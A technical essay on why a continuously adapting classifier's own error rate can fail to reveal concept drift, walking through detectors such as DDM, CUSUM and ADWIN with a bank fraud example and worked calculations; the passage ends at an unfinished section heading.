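# Why a continuously adapting model's own error rate cannot reveal a change in its criteria

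## How a model that keeps learning is watched through its own errors

Concept drift is a change over time in the data a predictive model works on. A classifier trained on last year's card payments may do badly on this year's because customers pay differently or thieves have found new methods. One response is to let the model keep learning while it is in use, so that it adapts to the new data. Another is to add a drift detector, which tracks the model's mistakes and alerts somebody when they become more frequent. Many organisations want both. A bank needs its fraud model to stay accurate, and its staff need to know when fraud has changed because they may have to investigate. The two responses conflict, because continued learning removes the mistakes that the detector uses to identify drift.

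A bank might use such a model to screen payments for fraud. Each payment arrives with its attributes (the amount, the hour, the kind of shop, the country), and the model either passes it or blocks it as fraud. A label arrives later, when the cardholder confirms or disputes the payment or an investigator closes the case. The model adjusts itself to that label and goes on to the next payment. This is the *live model*, and the labels it learns from are its *training labels*.

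Three things can change here. The world can change, as when thieves who used to buy electronics at night start testing stolen cards with small purchases at petrol stations. The labels can change even when the world does not. Suppose that in March the investigators begin to file disputes over subscriptions that customers forgot to cancel as fraud, when they used to file them as complaints. The same payment now gets a different label. The model's *criteria* can also change, meaning the decision rule that maps inputs to decisions at a given moment. For example, the model passed a payment of 40 euros to a streaming service in February but blocks an identical one in April. A change in criteria usually follows a change in the world or in the labels, but a run of mistaken labels can also cause one in a model that keeps learning. The bank may or may not have wanted the new rule.

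### Predict, score, learn

The standard procedure for such a model runs through the same steps on every case. The live model predicts from the attributes alone. The system then compares the prediction with the label and records a 1 for an error or a 0 for a correct decision. Only after that does the model learn from the case. The technical name is "prequential" evaluation, short for predictive sequential, and Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, define the prequential error after i cases as the plain average of the record so far:

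Pᵢ = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eᵢ) / i

The share of errors in this record is the live model's *own error rate*.

The system scores the model on each disputed payment before the model learns from it. Every case is therefore a test on unseen material, and the bank does not need to set labelled cases aside for testing. If the model learned from the payment first, it could score perfectly by storing the answer and still be useless on the next payment.

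The model keeps changing between the first payment and the ten-thousandth, so the average Pᵢ describes a succession of models rather than any single one. On a stable stream, it overstates the current model's error because it still includes mistakes from early in learning. The 2012 paper corrects for this by forgetting old errors, either by averaging over a sliding window of the last w cases or by applying a fading factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks the weight of every older error each time a new case arrives. With a factor of 0.995, an error 3,000 cases back carries a weight of about 3 in 10 million.

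The textbook cycle also assumes that each label arrives before the next prediction. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) state this assumption for the alarms they study in *The Blind Spot Paradox*. It rarely holds for card fraud, because a dispute can take weeks and some payments never get a label. The bank can still compute the error on the labelled payments, but an alarm based on those errors is late by at least the delay in the labels.

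### Real and virtual drift

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026), a survey of detection methods, gives the usual definitions of real and virtual drift. *Real drift* is a change in P(y|X), the probability of a label given the input, so that a different label now goes with the same input. One of the survey's examples is the appearance of a new strain of an illness, after which the same symptoms point to a different diagnosis. *Virtual drift* is a change in P(X), how often each kind of input arrives, while the labels for each input stay the same. The survey gives the example of a weather model that learned from autumn data and then starts to receive winter data.

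At the bank, the December rush of gift-buying is virtual drift, as long as each kind of payment is as suspicious as it was before. The petrol-station tactic is real drift, because a small purchase that used to mean nothing now often means theft. (Khan and Sadaoui also use a credit-card example but swap the two names. That looks like a slip, because their own definitions fit the usage here.) Pure cases are probably uncommon. A new tactic also brings more payments at petrol stations, and the survey calls such changes mixed drift. Virtual drift can also raise the error rate, when the new inputs are of a kind that was rare in the data the model learned from.

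Both definitions refer only to the data and leave out the model's criteria. A new method of theft and a new filing policy among the investigators both count as real drift, because the stream contains one label per payment and no record of why somebody chose it.

Researchers call drift sudden when the new pattern replaces the old at one moment, gradual when the two mix for a while, and recurring when an old pattern comes back. Synthetic tests often use an extreme form of sudden drift. In SINE1, a standard test stream, every point below a sine curve belongs to the positive class until the moment of change and to the negative class afterward.

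### Alarms that add errors up

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, dates from 2004. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, treat the errors as a series of coin tosses. After i cases the detector has an error rate pᵢ and its standard deviation

sᵢ = √( pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i )

As long as the data are stable, the error rate should fall while the model learns, and the standard deviation shrinks as cases accumulate. The detector stores the values pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ from the moment at which pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest. It then applies two tests to every new case:

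- warning, if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 2sₘᵢₙ
- drift, if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 3sₘᵢₙ

People usually describe these as alarms at two and three standard deviations. But sᵢ is also on the left side of each inequality, so the error rate has to rise by only about one standard deviation for a warning and two for an alarm.

Suppose the fraud model has handled 1,000 payments with an error rate of 10 percent, its best so far. The standard deviation is then just under 1 percentage point, and the warning and alarm limits are about 11.9 and 12.8 percent. Now thieves change their method, and the model gets 30 percent of new payments wrong from then on. The pooled error rate climbs slowly because it still includes the 1,000 old payments. On average, the warning comes after about 50 more payments and the alarm after slightly more than 100. If the change had come after 10,000 payments, the alarm would have taken about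 300, because the new errors would be averaged over a longer record.

After a warning, the system stores the incoming cases. If an alarm follows, it trains a new model on those cases alone and discards the old one. If the error rate falls back instead, it treats the warning as false and changes nothing. Rebuilding the model can greatly reduce its error. On SINE1, a neural network ended with an error of 0.019 when DDM triggered the rebuilding, and 0.489 without the detector. The system makes its main adaptation only after detecting a change, whereas a continuously learning model adapts without waiting for detection.

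CUSUM, the cumulative sum, is half a century older than DDM. The statistician E. S. Page devised it in 1954 for quality control in industry. In the one-sided form that Minato and colleagues apply to a classifier's errors, the detector updates a single number after each case:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − p₀ − δ)

Here eₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, p₀ is the normal error rate, and δ is a small rise in that rate that the operator is willing to ignore. The alarm sounds when Sₜ reaches a threshold λ. With p₀ at 0.10 and δ at 0.01, each error adds 0.89 to the sum and each correct decision subtracts 0.11. At the normal error rate the sum tends to fall, and the floor at zero prevents a long run of correct decisions from offsetting later errors. At an error rate of 30 percent, the sum rises by 0.19 per case on average and reaches a threshold of 25 after about 130 cases.

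In general, the expected delay is roughly λ/(Δe − δ), where Δe is the *error jump*, the immediate rise in the error rate that the change would cause if the model stopped learning. The formula holds only while the error rate stays up. Doubling the threshold λ to 50 makes false alarms much rarer but also doubles the delay, to about 260 cases in the example, and no setting of λ avoids this trade-off.

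The Page-Hinkley test is closely related to CUSUM but does not require knowing the normal error rate in advance. Its baseline is x̄, the average of the observations so far. The test keeps a running sum mₜ of the differences (x − x̄ − δ), tracks the lowest value Mₜ that this sum has reached, and raises an alarm when mₜ − Mₜ exceeds λ. Measuring from the lowest point has the same effect as the floor at zero in CUSUM. Unlike a fixed baseline, x̄ creeps upwards after a change because the new errors enter the average too.

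EDDM is a variant of DDM meant for gradual changes. It tracks the mean and standard deviation of the distance between consecutive errors. It warns when the mean plus two standard deviations drops below 95 percent of its highest value so far, and signals drift when it drops below 90 percent.

### Alarms that compare two stretches

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, works on another principle. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare the user from guessing in advance how long a window should be. The detector keeps a window W of recent errors, cuts it into an older and a newer part, and compares the average error in the two. It declares drift when the difference is larger than

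ε = √( (1/2m) · ln(4|W|/δ) )

In this formula |W| is the length of the whole window, m grows with the lengths of the two parts (Khan and Sadaoui give it as their harmonic mean), and δ is a confidence setting, unrelated to the tolerance in CUSUM. Short parts make ε large, so a handful of errors cannot trigger a detection. ADWIN drops the old part after it detects a change and lets the window grow when it detects none. The threshold comes from the Hoeffding bound, which limits how far an average over n observations is likely to differ from the true mean. This let Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

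The difference between these two families matters a good deal once the model is learning. A *cumulative detector*, such as CUSUM, Page-Hinkley or DDM, adds up or pools errors until they cross a threshold. Whether it signals a change depends roughly on the size of the rise in the error rate multiplied by its duration, so a large rise that lasts 50 cases may contribute less than a modest one that lasts 500. A *windowed detector*, such as ADWIN, compares the error rate in a recent stretch with the rate in an earlier one, without keeping a running total. It needs enough recent cases to establish the difference, and that number grows quickly as the change gets smaller. Halving the error jump roughly doubles CUSUM's delay but about quadruples the number of cases ADWIN needs.

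An experiment in the 2012 paper shows how much a long memory can delay or prevent detection. Gama and colleagues gave the Page-Hinkley test three different summaries of the same errors, which were the average over the whole history, the average over a sliding window, and the fading average. They used four kinds of synthetic stream, each with one abrupt change, and two versions of an incremental decision tree, with ten runs for each of the eight combinations. With the whole-history average, the test detected the change in only one combination, after nearly 20,000 cases. With a fading average, the delay in that combination fell to about 840 cases at the shortest memory tried. Across all the combinations, the sliding-window and fading averages missed the change in only a few runs and caused no false alarms. The experiment shows that a detector can miss a lasting change simply because old successes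 outweigh new errors in the average. It doesn't compare Page-Hinkley with ADWIN, because it varied the input to a cumulative test.

### Trees that learn while in use

Many models in this field are decision trees. A payment enters at the root, passes through a series of tests ("amount above 200 euros?", "new country?") and ends in a leaf, which holds the decision. An ordinary tree needs all its training data at once. *Mining High-Speed Data Streams*, by Domingos and Hulten, introduced the Hoeffding tree, which learns from each case once and then discards it.

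Such a tree learns at two speeds. Each leaf counts the labels of the cases that have reached it, updates these counts with every new label and, in the original version, predicts the most frequent one. A leaf that has collected 40 legitimate payments and 10 frauds will start to block payments after 31 more frauds in a row. This changes the criteria for every payment that reaches that leaf, although the tree's structure stays the same. An old leaf with thousands of cases changes its prediction much more slowly.

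The slower process is growth. For each leaf the algorithm computes how well every available attribute would separate the labels, and it replaces the leaf with a new test once the best attribute leads the second best by more than

ε = √( R² ln(1/δ) / 2n )

This is the Hoeffding bound again, with n the number of cases at the leaf, R the range of the measure of separation, and δ the accepted risk of choosing the wrong attribute. If the best attribute leads the second best by a tenth of the range, a few hundred cases are enough to choose it. Domingos and Hulten assumed a stable stream, and a tree of this kind cannot undo a test chosen under old conditions.

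The adaptive random forest consists of several Hoeffding trees that vote on each case. Minato and colleagues used ten in their experiments. To make the trees differ, the algorithm gives each case a random weight for each tree, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 6, and considers only a random subset of the attributes for each new test. Each tree also has a detector, usually ADWIN, that monitors its errors. When the detector reaches a warning level, the forest starts training a replacement tree in the background, which learns from incoming cases but does not vote yet. If the detector then signals drift, the new tree immediately takes the old one's place.

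The forest adapts by updating the leaves of all its trees after every label and by replacing whole trees when an internal detector fires. Minato and colleagues saw their forest occasionally replace trees on streams in which nothing had changed, so its criteria can change even when the world and the labels stay the same.

The bank would also put an alarm outside the forest to tell its staff when fraud has changed. This outer alarm may be a CUSUM or a second ADWIN, and it takes as input the whole forest's errors, recorded as a series of zeros and ones. The internal detectors and the outer alarm respond to the same change in the data, but only the internal ones alter the model. By the time the outer alarm has enough errors to signal a change, the forest may already have changed its leaves or replaced a tree, and the next errors come from a different model. What can a detector pick up when the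 model that produces its input is learning?

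## The case for trusting the error rate

A detector attached to a learning model can still pick up a good deal. A common objection is that detectors such as DDM need a model that does not change. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a paper on forecasting cloud server load, lists "mistake-rate stationarity under a stable classifier" among the assumptions behind the classical detectors, but that description is wrong for DDM. The paper's main criticism is that these detectors do badly on forecasting errors, which are not binary.

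### What DDM assumes

Gama and colleagues assume that the error rate falls as a model learns from stable data. They took this assumption from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory of how much data a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. With unlimited data, the error rate approaches the Bayes error, the lowest error that any rule could achieve on that distribution. A significant rise then suggests that the distribution has changed and that the current model no longer fits it. The learner in this argument improves from case to case, so both the classifier and its error rate change. A frozen model also fits the argument, because its error rate stays steady on stable data, but DDM doesn't require one.

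If stable data never produce a lasting rise in error, a lasting rise is evidence that the data have changed, and this holds for a learning model too. A silent alarm is harder to interpret. To conclude from a flat error rate that nothing has changed, the bank must also assume that every change raises the error by enough, and for long enough, to trigger the alarm. Gama and colleagues state that the error will increase when the distribution changes, and their learners behaved that way. Without a detector, the error of the neural network and the decision tree rose sharply after the first change and never returned to its earlier level. To check for false alarms, they ran DDM with a decision tree on census data from a single point in time, where the rule should be constant, and it never signalled drift.

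DDM does monitor a fixed model when it runs as a wrapper around a batch learner, which trains once and doesn't change until an alarm triggers retraining. In the 2004 paper, DDM can also run inside an online learner, but the test on Australian electricity prices used the wrapper. The task was to predict whether the price would be above or below its recent average. On the last day of data, a decision tree trained only on the period DDM selected had an error of 10.4 percent, compared with 18.7 percent for a tree trained on all earlier data and 12.5 percent for one trained on the last year. To see how much better one could do, Gama and colleagues tried 134 training periods and kept the one with the lowest error on the test day itself, which was also 10.4 percent. On the last week of data, the error was 19.9 percent with DDM's choice and 19.0 percent with the best period. These results measure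 how well DDM chooses training data, which is mainly what its inventors wanted it to do.

DDM's coin-toss formula also requires a constant chance of error, but that chance changes whenever the model learns. Harel, Crammer and colleagues (2014) point out in *Concept Drift Detection Through Resampling* that errors computed online are not independent either. The 95 and 99 percent confidence levels that Gama and colleagues attach to the warning and the alarm are therefore approximate. The estimate of CUSUM's delay depends more heavily on a fixed model, because it holds only if the error stays high.

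A model's error also normally falls as it learns. DDM reacts only to a rise in error, but ADWIN reacts to a change in either direction and can raise an alarm because the model has improved. *Dually Hierarchical Drift Adaptation for Online Configuration Performance Learning* (2025) describes this problem and pairs ADWIN with a filter that passes on a change only if the error is rising. Such a filter lets a windowed detector monitor a learning model without treating its improvement as drift.

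### When a higher loss means that retraining pays

The assumption behind DDM makes an alarm credible. It does not establish that the error rises whenever the model needs attention. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, looked for conditions under which it does. They work with the loss, a number that measures how bad a model's predictions are. If every error costs 1 and every correct decision 0, the average loss is the error rate. They compare two time windows, which could be February and April at the bank, and define three kinds of "model drift":

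- *H-model drift* concerns the set H of rules that the model could adopt. In the strong form, no single rule in H comes close to the best possible loss in both months. In the weak form, some rule that was close to the best in February is no longer close to it in April.
- *A-model drift* concerns the learning algorithm A. A model that learned from February's cases does worse in April than a model that learned from April's cases, by at least some fixed margin and with high probability. In other words, retraining pays.
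- *ℓ-model drift* concerns the loss itself. A rule that was close to the best in February has a higher loss in April than it had in February.

The weak form of H-model drift covers the arrival of kinds of cases the model has not seen before. Suppose the bank sees no payments from Portugal in February, so a model can treat them in any way without making an error. In April, such payments start to arrive. One rule could have handled both months perfectly, but the model learned from February's cases may not be that rule.

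A bank could find out whether retraining would help by training a second model and comparing the two. Monitoring the current model's loss takes less work, and Theorem 3 of the 2022 paper gives two conditions under which it leads to the same answer. First, the learning algorithm must be consistent, meaning that with enough data its loss gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable in H. Second, that lowest loss must be the same in both windows. Under these conditions, A-model drift occurs exactly when the first window's model has a higher loss in the second window.

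The reason is short enough to write down. Let L₁(h) and L₂(h) be the loss of a model h in the first and second window, and let L₁\* and L₂\* be the lowest losses that any rule in H can reach there. The model h₁ learned from the first window and h₂ from the second. With enough data, consistency makes L₁(h₁) nearly equal to L₁\* and L₂(h₂) nearly equal to L₂\*. Then

rise in loss = L₂(h₁) − L₁(h₁) ≈ L₂(h₁) − L₁\*

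gain from retraining = L₂(h₁) − L₂(h₂) ≈ L₂(h₁) − L₂\*

The two quantities differ only by L₂\* − L₁\*, the change in the lowest possible loss, so they are equal when that change is zero. Suppose the best rule errs on 5 percent of cases in both February and April, and February's model errs on 20 percent in April. The error has risen by 15 points, and a new model would lower it by 15 points.

Both lines contain L₂(h₁), the loss in the second window of a model that learned only from the first, so the theorem compares the same model in both windows, with no learning in between. Hinder and colleagues say the typical stream learner updates its model after every case, and they present the theorem as a justification for running drift detectors on the resulting errors. The theorem does justify drift detectors for a system that trains a model, leaves it unchanged and retrains it after an alarm. But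 for a model that keeps updating, only the first prediction in April comes from h₁. Every later one comes from a model already updated on some of April's labels, so the recorded rise in error can be much smaller than L₂(h₁) − L₁(h₁), as Minato and colleagues found.

Part of the result still applies to the live model. At any moment in April, retraining could still reduce the model's loss by the difference between its current loss and L₂\*. If the lowest possible loss has not changed and the live model's error is back at its February level, retraining would gain almost nothing. The error rate is then a good guide to whether the model needs retraining now, although the bank can no longer use it to tell whether the data or the criteria have changed since February. This is probably the strongest point in favor of an adapting model's error rate, and the practical argument below builds on it.

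### How a change in noise misleads

Requiring the lowest loss to stay constant is demanding, because any change in label noise breaks the condition. Suppose the bank's investigators grow careless and label some cases wrongly at random. The old rule is still the best one available, but its error rises. In Hinder and colleagues' example, a third of all labels flip and the best rule's error rises from 0 to 1/3. Retraining gains nothing, so an alarm that recommends it would be false.

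The opposite failure requires noise to disappear at the same time as the best rule changes. The paper's example has four equally frequent cases with a single attribute. Two lie at −1 and 1, with labels 0 and 1 respectively. The other two both lie at 0 but have different labels, so every threshold gets at least one case wrong, and the lowest possible error is 1/4. A rule that answers 1 for everything above −1/2 achieves it. In the second window, the case at 0 with label 1 moves to 1/2. Without any further learning, the old rule still gets only the case at 0 wrong, so its error stays at 1/4, although a threshold at 1/4 would now make no errors. (The paper prints 1/2 for the old rule's loss in both windows, but the four cases give 1/4.)

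Hinder and colleagues also measured how different kinds of drift affect accuracy. They used eight synthetic datasets and three real ones, on electricity prices, forest cover and weather. They shuffled the real data to remove any drift of unknown origin before creating drift of their own. They created real drift by switching labels, and virtual drift by using a random decision tree to divide the inputs into regions. They trained eight learning algorithms, from a simple perceptron to a random forest, on a sample from one distribution and tested them on a sample from the same distribution or another one. They repeated this 1,000 times.

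Real drift lowered accuracy for every algorithm on every dataset. Virtual drift did too, except that the result was unclear for the perceptron and the linear support vector machine on one of the synthetic datasets. Both kinds together lowered accuracy more than virtual drift alone. A higher error rate is therefore a fairly dependable sign that something has changed, but we cannot tell from it whether the right label for a given payment has changed or only the mix of payments.

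A second part of the experiment suggests that old data is worth keeping after virtual drift. Algorithms that learned from both windows together nearly always did better than those that learned from one. After virtual drift, their accuracy was mostly indistinguishable from their accuracy without drift, and decision trees and nearest-neighbour models gained most from the extra cases. After real drift, their accuracy stayed below that level because the old labels contradicted the new ones. A bank that discards its old data after every alarm would therefore lose useful cases whenever the drift was only virtual. All of these models learned before they were tested, so the experiment fits the theorem's conditions and provides no evidence about a live model.

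The same group was more sceptical a year later. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, proved that no detector of real drift works on every possible stream. An unchanged loss may mean that there is no real drift, or that the model is too simple for the drift to show. They also ran six detectors on the errors of fixed models, over streams of 400 cases with the change in the middle. Most of the detectors, including DDM and Page-Hinkley, raised no alarms. Longer streams would have given them more data, but a detector can evidently fail to raise an alarm even when the model doesn't learn.

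### Why sound an alarm if the model has kept up?

The practical argument is that most of this is true but doesn't matter, because the bank uses a fraud model to get its decisions right. If thieves move to petrol stations and the model learns the new pattern within a few dozen payments, the decisions are as good as before, and an alarm would send staff to look for a problem that no longer exists.

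Harel and colleagues define a concept change of size Δ between two stretches of data as a change of at least Δ in the expected loss of a given predictor. Changes in the data that do not affect the loss do not count. They write that if a sensor breaks and its readings had little to do with the label, the change "should be ignored". Reacting to it could do harm, because a system that restarts its training after every alarm throws away usable data. They appeal to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one should solve the problem at hand directly rather than solve a harder one first. Detecting every change in a distribution with hundreds of attributes is very hard, and a bank that wants accurate decisions does not need to do it.

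Their definition, like the theorem above, applies to a predictor that learned from the first stretch and stays fixed on the second. By that standard, the petrol-station tactic is a concept change even if the live model adapts to it, because February's model would have done worse. Someone who applies the definition to the live model instead would find no concept change, because that model's loss hardly moves. The practical argument depends on this second reading, which is a choice about what to count as drift.

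A test by Harel and colleagues shows that the quality of the alarms may matter little for accuracy. They turned about 19,000 newsgroup posts into a stream in which a simulated user liked some subjects and disliked others, and at ten points they switched a third of these preferences. Their own detector compares the loss on new cases with the loss after many random reshufflings of old and new cases. It found 95 percent of the changes within 100 posts, and 92 percent of its alarms were correct. DDM found 67 percent of the changes, and only 24 percent of its alarms were correct. Yet the classifier's error rate was 19 percent with their detector and 21 percent with DDM. A classifier that had no detector and simply learned from the latest 500 posts had an error rate of 20 percent, compared with 38 percent without any forgetting. The classifier needed recent data, which it could get without knowing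 when the preferences had changed.

Read (2018), in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation*, goes further and proposes to do without drift detection. A detector fires only after the error has gone up significantly, and by then the model may have made many bad predictions. If the system responds by discarding a tree, it also loses whatever was still correct in it. The new tree starts with little data and is unreliable, which is one reason why people combine many trees, at a considerable cost in computing time. Read would rather let the model move along with the data, by gradient descent. For a linear model the update after each case is

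θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + λ xₜ (yₜ − xₜᵀθₜ)

Here θ denotes the model's weights, x the attributes of the case and y its label. The term in brackets is how far off the prediction was, so a larger miss leads to a larger correction. The learning rate λ sets the size of the steps. In ordinary training λ usually shrinks towards zero, but on a changing stream it has to stay well above zero, or the model gradually stops adapting to the changes.

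Read illustrates this with a boundary between two classes that rotates at constant speed. The model starts in the wrong place and catches up, so its error falls while the rotation continues. The error depends on the gap between the model's boundary and the true one, not on how far both have moved. Suppose, to simplify, that the true boundary moves by one unit per case and each update closes a tenth of the existing gap. The gap then settles at ten units, whether the boundary has moved 100 units or 10,000. Read considers this a success because the model's performance improves during the drift.

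Gradient descent also achieved respectable accuracy. Read gave it products of the attributes as extra inputs and compared it with an adaptive random forest of 100 trees. On a synthetic stream with constant drift, gradient descent was right in 95.1 percent of cases and the forest in 93.6 percent. The forest was more accurate on electricity prices, at 86.2 percent to 85.9, and on forest cover, at 93.9 percent to 92.6, but it sometimes took ten times as long to run, or longer. Read accepts that resetting the model suits an abrupt and complete change, in which the old and new tasks are unrelated, but considers such changes unlikely in practice. The paper also calls for more work on sudden and gradual drift.

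The two real datasets are weaker evidence than these percentages suggest. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) report in *The Window Dilemma* that a predictor which only repeats the last label is right in 84.8 percent of cases on the electricity data and 91.4 percent on forest cover. Consecutive labels in these streams are often the same, so a model can score well without following any drift.

Their wider comparison nevertheless supports Read's main point. On 11 real or partly real streams, they compared models with and without drift detectors. Those without included ordinary random forests that retrained every 50 cases whether or not anything had changed. The models without detectors often did better, and the type of classifier often mattered more than whether it used a detector. Gower-Winter and colleagues also warn that better accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that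 a detector has found real changes, because a detector that fires often makes the model retrain often on recent data, which can improve accuracy by itself.

Retraining a model when nothing is changing lowers its accuracy. Hinder and colleagues (2023) ran three kinds of model on stable streams of 1,000 cases and reset them at fixed intervals of 25 to 1,000 cases. The more often they reset a model, the lower its average accuracy was. A system that adapts smoothly and raises no alarm for a change it has already absorbed avoids this loss of accuracy and spares the bank's staff some pointless investigations.

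### What this takes for granted

All of these results assume that the labels are correct. When the investigators started to file forgotten subscriptions as fraud, the live model learned to block such payments, and its error rate returned to normal. By the practical argument, nothing is wrong, because the model's predictions match the labels again. But someone at the bank might have objected to the new policy or not known about it. The error rate only measures how often the model disagrees with the investigators, so it can't show whether they are right.

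The argument also assumes that only error matters. A bank may consider a missed theft worse than a blocked purchase, but it can give the two mistakes different weights because the method of Harel and colleagues works with any bounded loss. Every such loss still depends only on how the decisions compare with the labels, and two rules with the same loss may turn away different customers.

People can also want an alarm for reasons other than accuracy. Hinder and colleagues distinguish systems that must keep performing a task while the data change from systems built to monitor something. In the second group, the drift itself matters because it may indicate an attack on a computer network or a leak in a water supply. They note that most methods nevertheless track a model's loss in both situations. At the bank, the live model may block every stolen card at the petrol stations. The error rate then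 stays steady and gives the fraud team no reason to look for the gang behind the stolen cards.

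## The case that fast learning erases the evidence

After the thieves move to petrol stations, the live model needs some labelled cases before it can recognise the new payments. Until then it makes more errors than usual. This temporary rise, the *error transient*, is the only evidence of the change that an alarm on the error rate can detect. If the alarm reaches its threshold during the transient, the staff learn of the change. If the model recovers first, the alarm probably stays silent. Minato and colleagues treat this as a race between learning and detection, and call it a blind spot when the transient ends before the alarm. For a CUSUM, this happens when the model recovers in fewer cases than the expected delay, λ/(Δe − δ).

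### A running average after a jump

The simplest learner tracks a single number, such as the average amount of a card payment. After each observation x it corrects its estimate m by a fixed share a of the error:

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + a(xₜ − mₜ)

The share a is the learning rate. (Read's gradient-descent update reduces to this formula when the model has one weight and a constant attribute.) Suppose the estimate is exactly right until the true value jumps by d and stays there. Leaving out random noise, the first error is d. The correction is ad, so the next error is d(1 − a), and after k corrections the error is

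d(1 − a)ᵏ

With a jump of 10 euros and a learning rate of 0.1, the errors are 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on. They fall below 1 euro after 22 corrections. Added up over all future cases they come to

d + d(1 − a) + d(1 − a)² + … = d/a

or 100 euros in the example. If the estimate had stayed frozen, the errors would have reached the same total after ten cases and gone on growing by 10 euros per case.

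The estimate moves by a times each error, so its total movement is a × d/a = d. The error returns to zero because the estimate has moved by the full amount of the change. The current error is then the same after a jump of 10 euros as after a jump of 1,000, but the estimate differs from its old value by the size of the jump. Anyone who had recorded the old estimate could subtract it from the new one to find the change, which is the idea behind a frozen reference.

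The faster the model learns, the smaller the total error a change produces. At a learning rate of 0.5 the errors total 20 euros, and at a rate of 1, where the estimate copies the last observation, there is a single error of 10 euros. A detector that adds up errors can never collect more than d/a, the size of the change divided by the learning rate, from the change itself, however long it runs.

### The same change with and without learning

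The calculation carries over to a classifier's error rate. Suppose the fraud model normally gets 5 percent of payments wrong, and the new tactic raises this to 35 percent, an error jump of 0.30. The model then learns, and its excess error after t cases is

0.30 · e^(−t/40)

With a time constant of 40, the excess falls to 37 percent of its starting value in 40 cases. A running average with a learning rate of 0.025 follows nearly the same curve. The figures below are expected values and assume that the CUSUM starts at zero.

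If the model is frozen, a CUSUM with a threshold of 25 and a tolerance of 0.01 grows by 0.29 per case and reaches the threshold after about 86 cases. If the model learns, the sum also grows by 0.29 at first, but by less with each case. The whole transient contains only 0.30 × 40 = 12 excess errors, so the sum would fall far short of 25 even with no tolerance. The sum peaks after 40 · ln 30 ≈ 136 cases, when the excess error rate has fallen to the tolerance. By then the excess errors have added 11.6 and the tolerance has subtracted 1.4, which leaves a peak of about 10. With the same jump, the sum would reach 25 only if the model learned much more slowly, with a time constant of nearly 100 cases.

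The outcome is similar with DDM. After 2,000 cases at 5 percent error, the standard deviation of the error rate is 0.49 percentage points, so the warning limit is 5.97 percent and the drift limit is 6.46 percent. With a frozen model, the pooled error rate plus its standard deviation passes the warning limit after about 32 cases and the drift limit after about 65. With the learning model, the same sum passes the warning limit after nearly 70 cases, peaks at about 6.04 percent after about 160, and falls back below the warning limit before 400, so DDM drops the warning. If the change had come after 10,000 cases, the same temporary rise in errors would not have produced even a warning.

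These figures are averages, and actual runs will vary around them. When the normal error rate is 5 percent, the learning model's sum has a standard deviation of about 4 at its peak. A threshold of 25 is then nearly four standard deviations above the expected peak, so chance alone would rarely trigger an alarm.

### A bound on the chance of an alarm

Proposition 1 of Minato and colleagues puts a limit on that luck. It simplifies the transient to a block: the error rate rises by Δe, stays up for W cases and then returns to normal at once. Let μ = Δe − δ be the average gain of the CUSUM per case during the block, s₀ the value of the sum when the change comes, and S\* the highest value it reaches before the block ends. Then

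P(S\* ≥ λ) ≤ W · exp( −(2/W) · (λ − s₀ − μW)₊² )

The product μW is the average evidence that the change produces. The bracketed expression is therefore the gap between the threshold and the level the sum would reach without random fluctuation. The small plus sign sets a negative gap to zero, in which case the right side is at least 1 and the proposition gives no information.

Only extra errors that occur by chance can close the gap. Over W cases, chance fluctuations in the number of errors are of the order of √W, so the formula divides the squared gap by W. Chance errors are very unlikely to close a gap of 13 in 40 cases but could fairly easily close it in 1,000. The exponential comes from an inequality in the same family as the Hoeffding bound in ADWIN. The formula multiplies the exponential by W because the floor at zero lets a CUSUM restart at any case, and the proof adds up the probabilities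 for all W starting points.

The second form of the proposition solves for the threshold. The detector misses the transient with a probability of at least 1 − ε if

λ ≥ s₀ + μW + √( (W/2) · ln(W/ε) )

The square root is a safety margin for random variation. When a transient is short or weak, this margin is larger than μW, so the outcome depends more on chance than on the size of the change.

If we pack the worked example's 12 excess errors into a block of 40 cases at the full height of 0.30, μW is 11.6. For ε = 0.05 the margin is also 11.6, so the sum is 23.2. A threshold of 25 is above this sum, so the CUSUM misses the block at least 95 percent of the time. The first form gives a tighter upper bound of 0.5 percent on the chance of an alarm.

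That result depends on s₀ and W. If earlier errors had already pushed the sum up to 5, the right side would exceed 1. W has no exact value, because a real transient fades gradually. Counting at full height all 136 cases up to the peak would give an average evidence of 39, well above the threshold, and the formula would again be uninformative. The proposition also identifies only thresholds that are too high to catch a transient. A threshold below the limit may still miss it.

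### Why a larger change can leave less evidence

For the running average, a larger jump always leaves more evidence, because the total is d/a and the learning rate a does not depend on d. A larger jump can leave less evidence only if the model recovers from it so much faster that doubling μ cuts W to less than half.

Decision trees can behave like this. Take the leaf from the first section, with its 40 legitimate payments and 10 frauds, which is wrong 20 percent of the time. Suppose that after the change 60 percent of the payments reaching the leaf are fraud. The legitimate payments' lead of 30 then shrinks by 0.2 per case on average, so the leaf takes about 150 cases to switch to blocking. Until then its error rate is 40 points above normal, and it makes about 60 excess errors. If 90 percent of the payments are fraud instead, the lead shrinks by 0.8 per case and the leaf switches after about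 38. Its error rate is 70 points above normal until then, but it makes only about 26 excess errors because it switches sooner. The difference widens after the switch, when the leaf is still wrong 40 percent of the time in the milder case, twice its old rate, and only 10 percent in the more drastic one.

Minato and colleagues measured this in a whole adaptive random forest, using synthetic streams with error jumps of up to 0.50. They recorded the highest value that a CUSUM reached after each change. The average peak rose from about 5 for a jump of 0.03 to a plateau near 33 for jumps between 0.19 and 0.25, then fell to about 19 for a jump of 0.50. Expressed as blocks, a jump of 0.25 lasted about 140 cases before the forest recovered, and a jump of 0.50 lasted only about 40.

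A threshold of 25 is below the plateau and above both ends of this curve, so a CUSUM with that setting should catch medium changes more often than very large ones. The bank might detect a moderate shift in fraud but miss a much larger one.

### Alarms that come after the recovery

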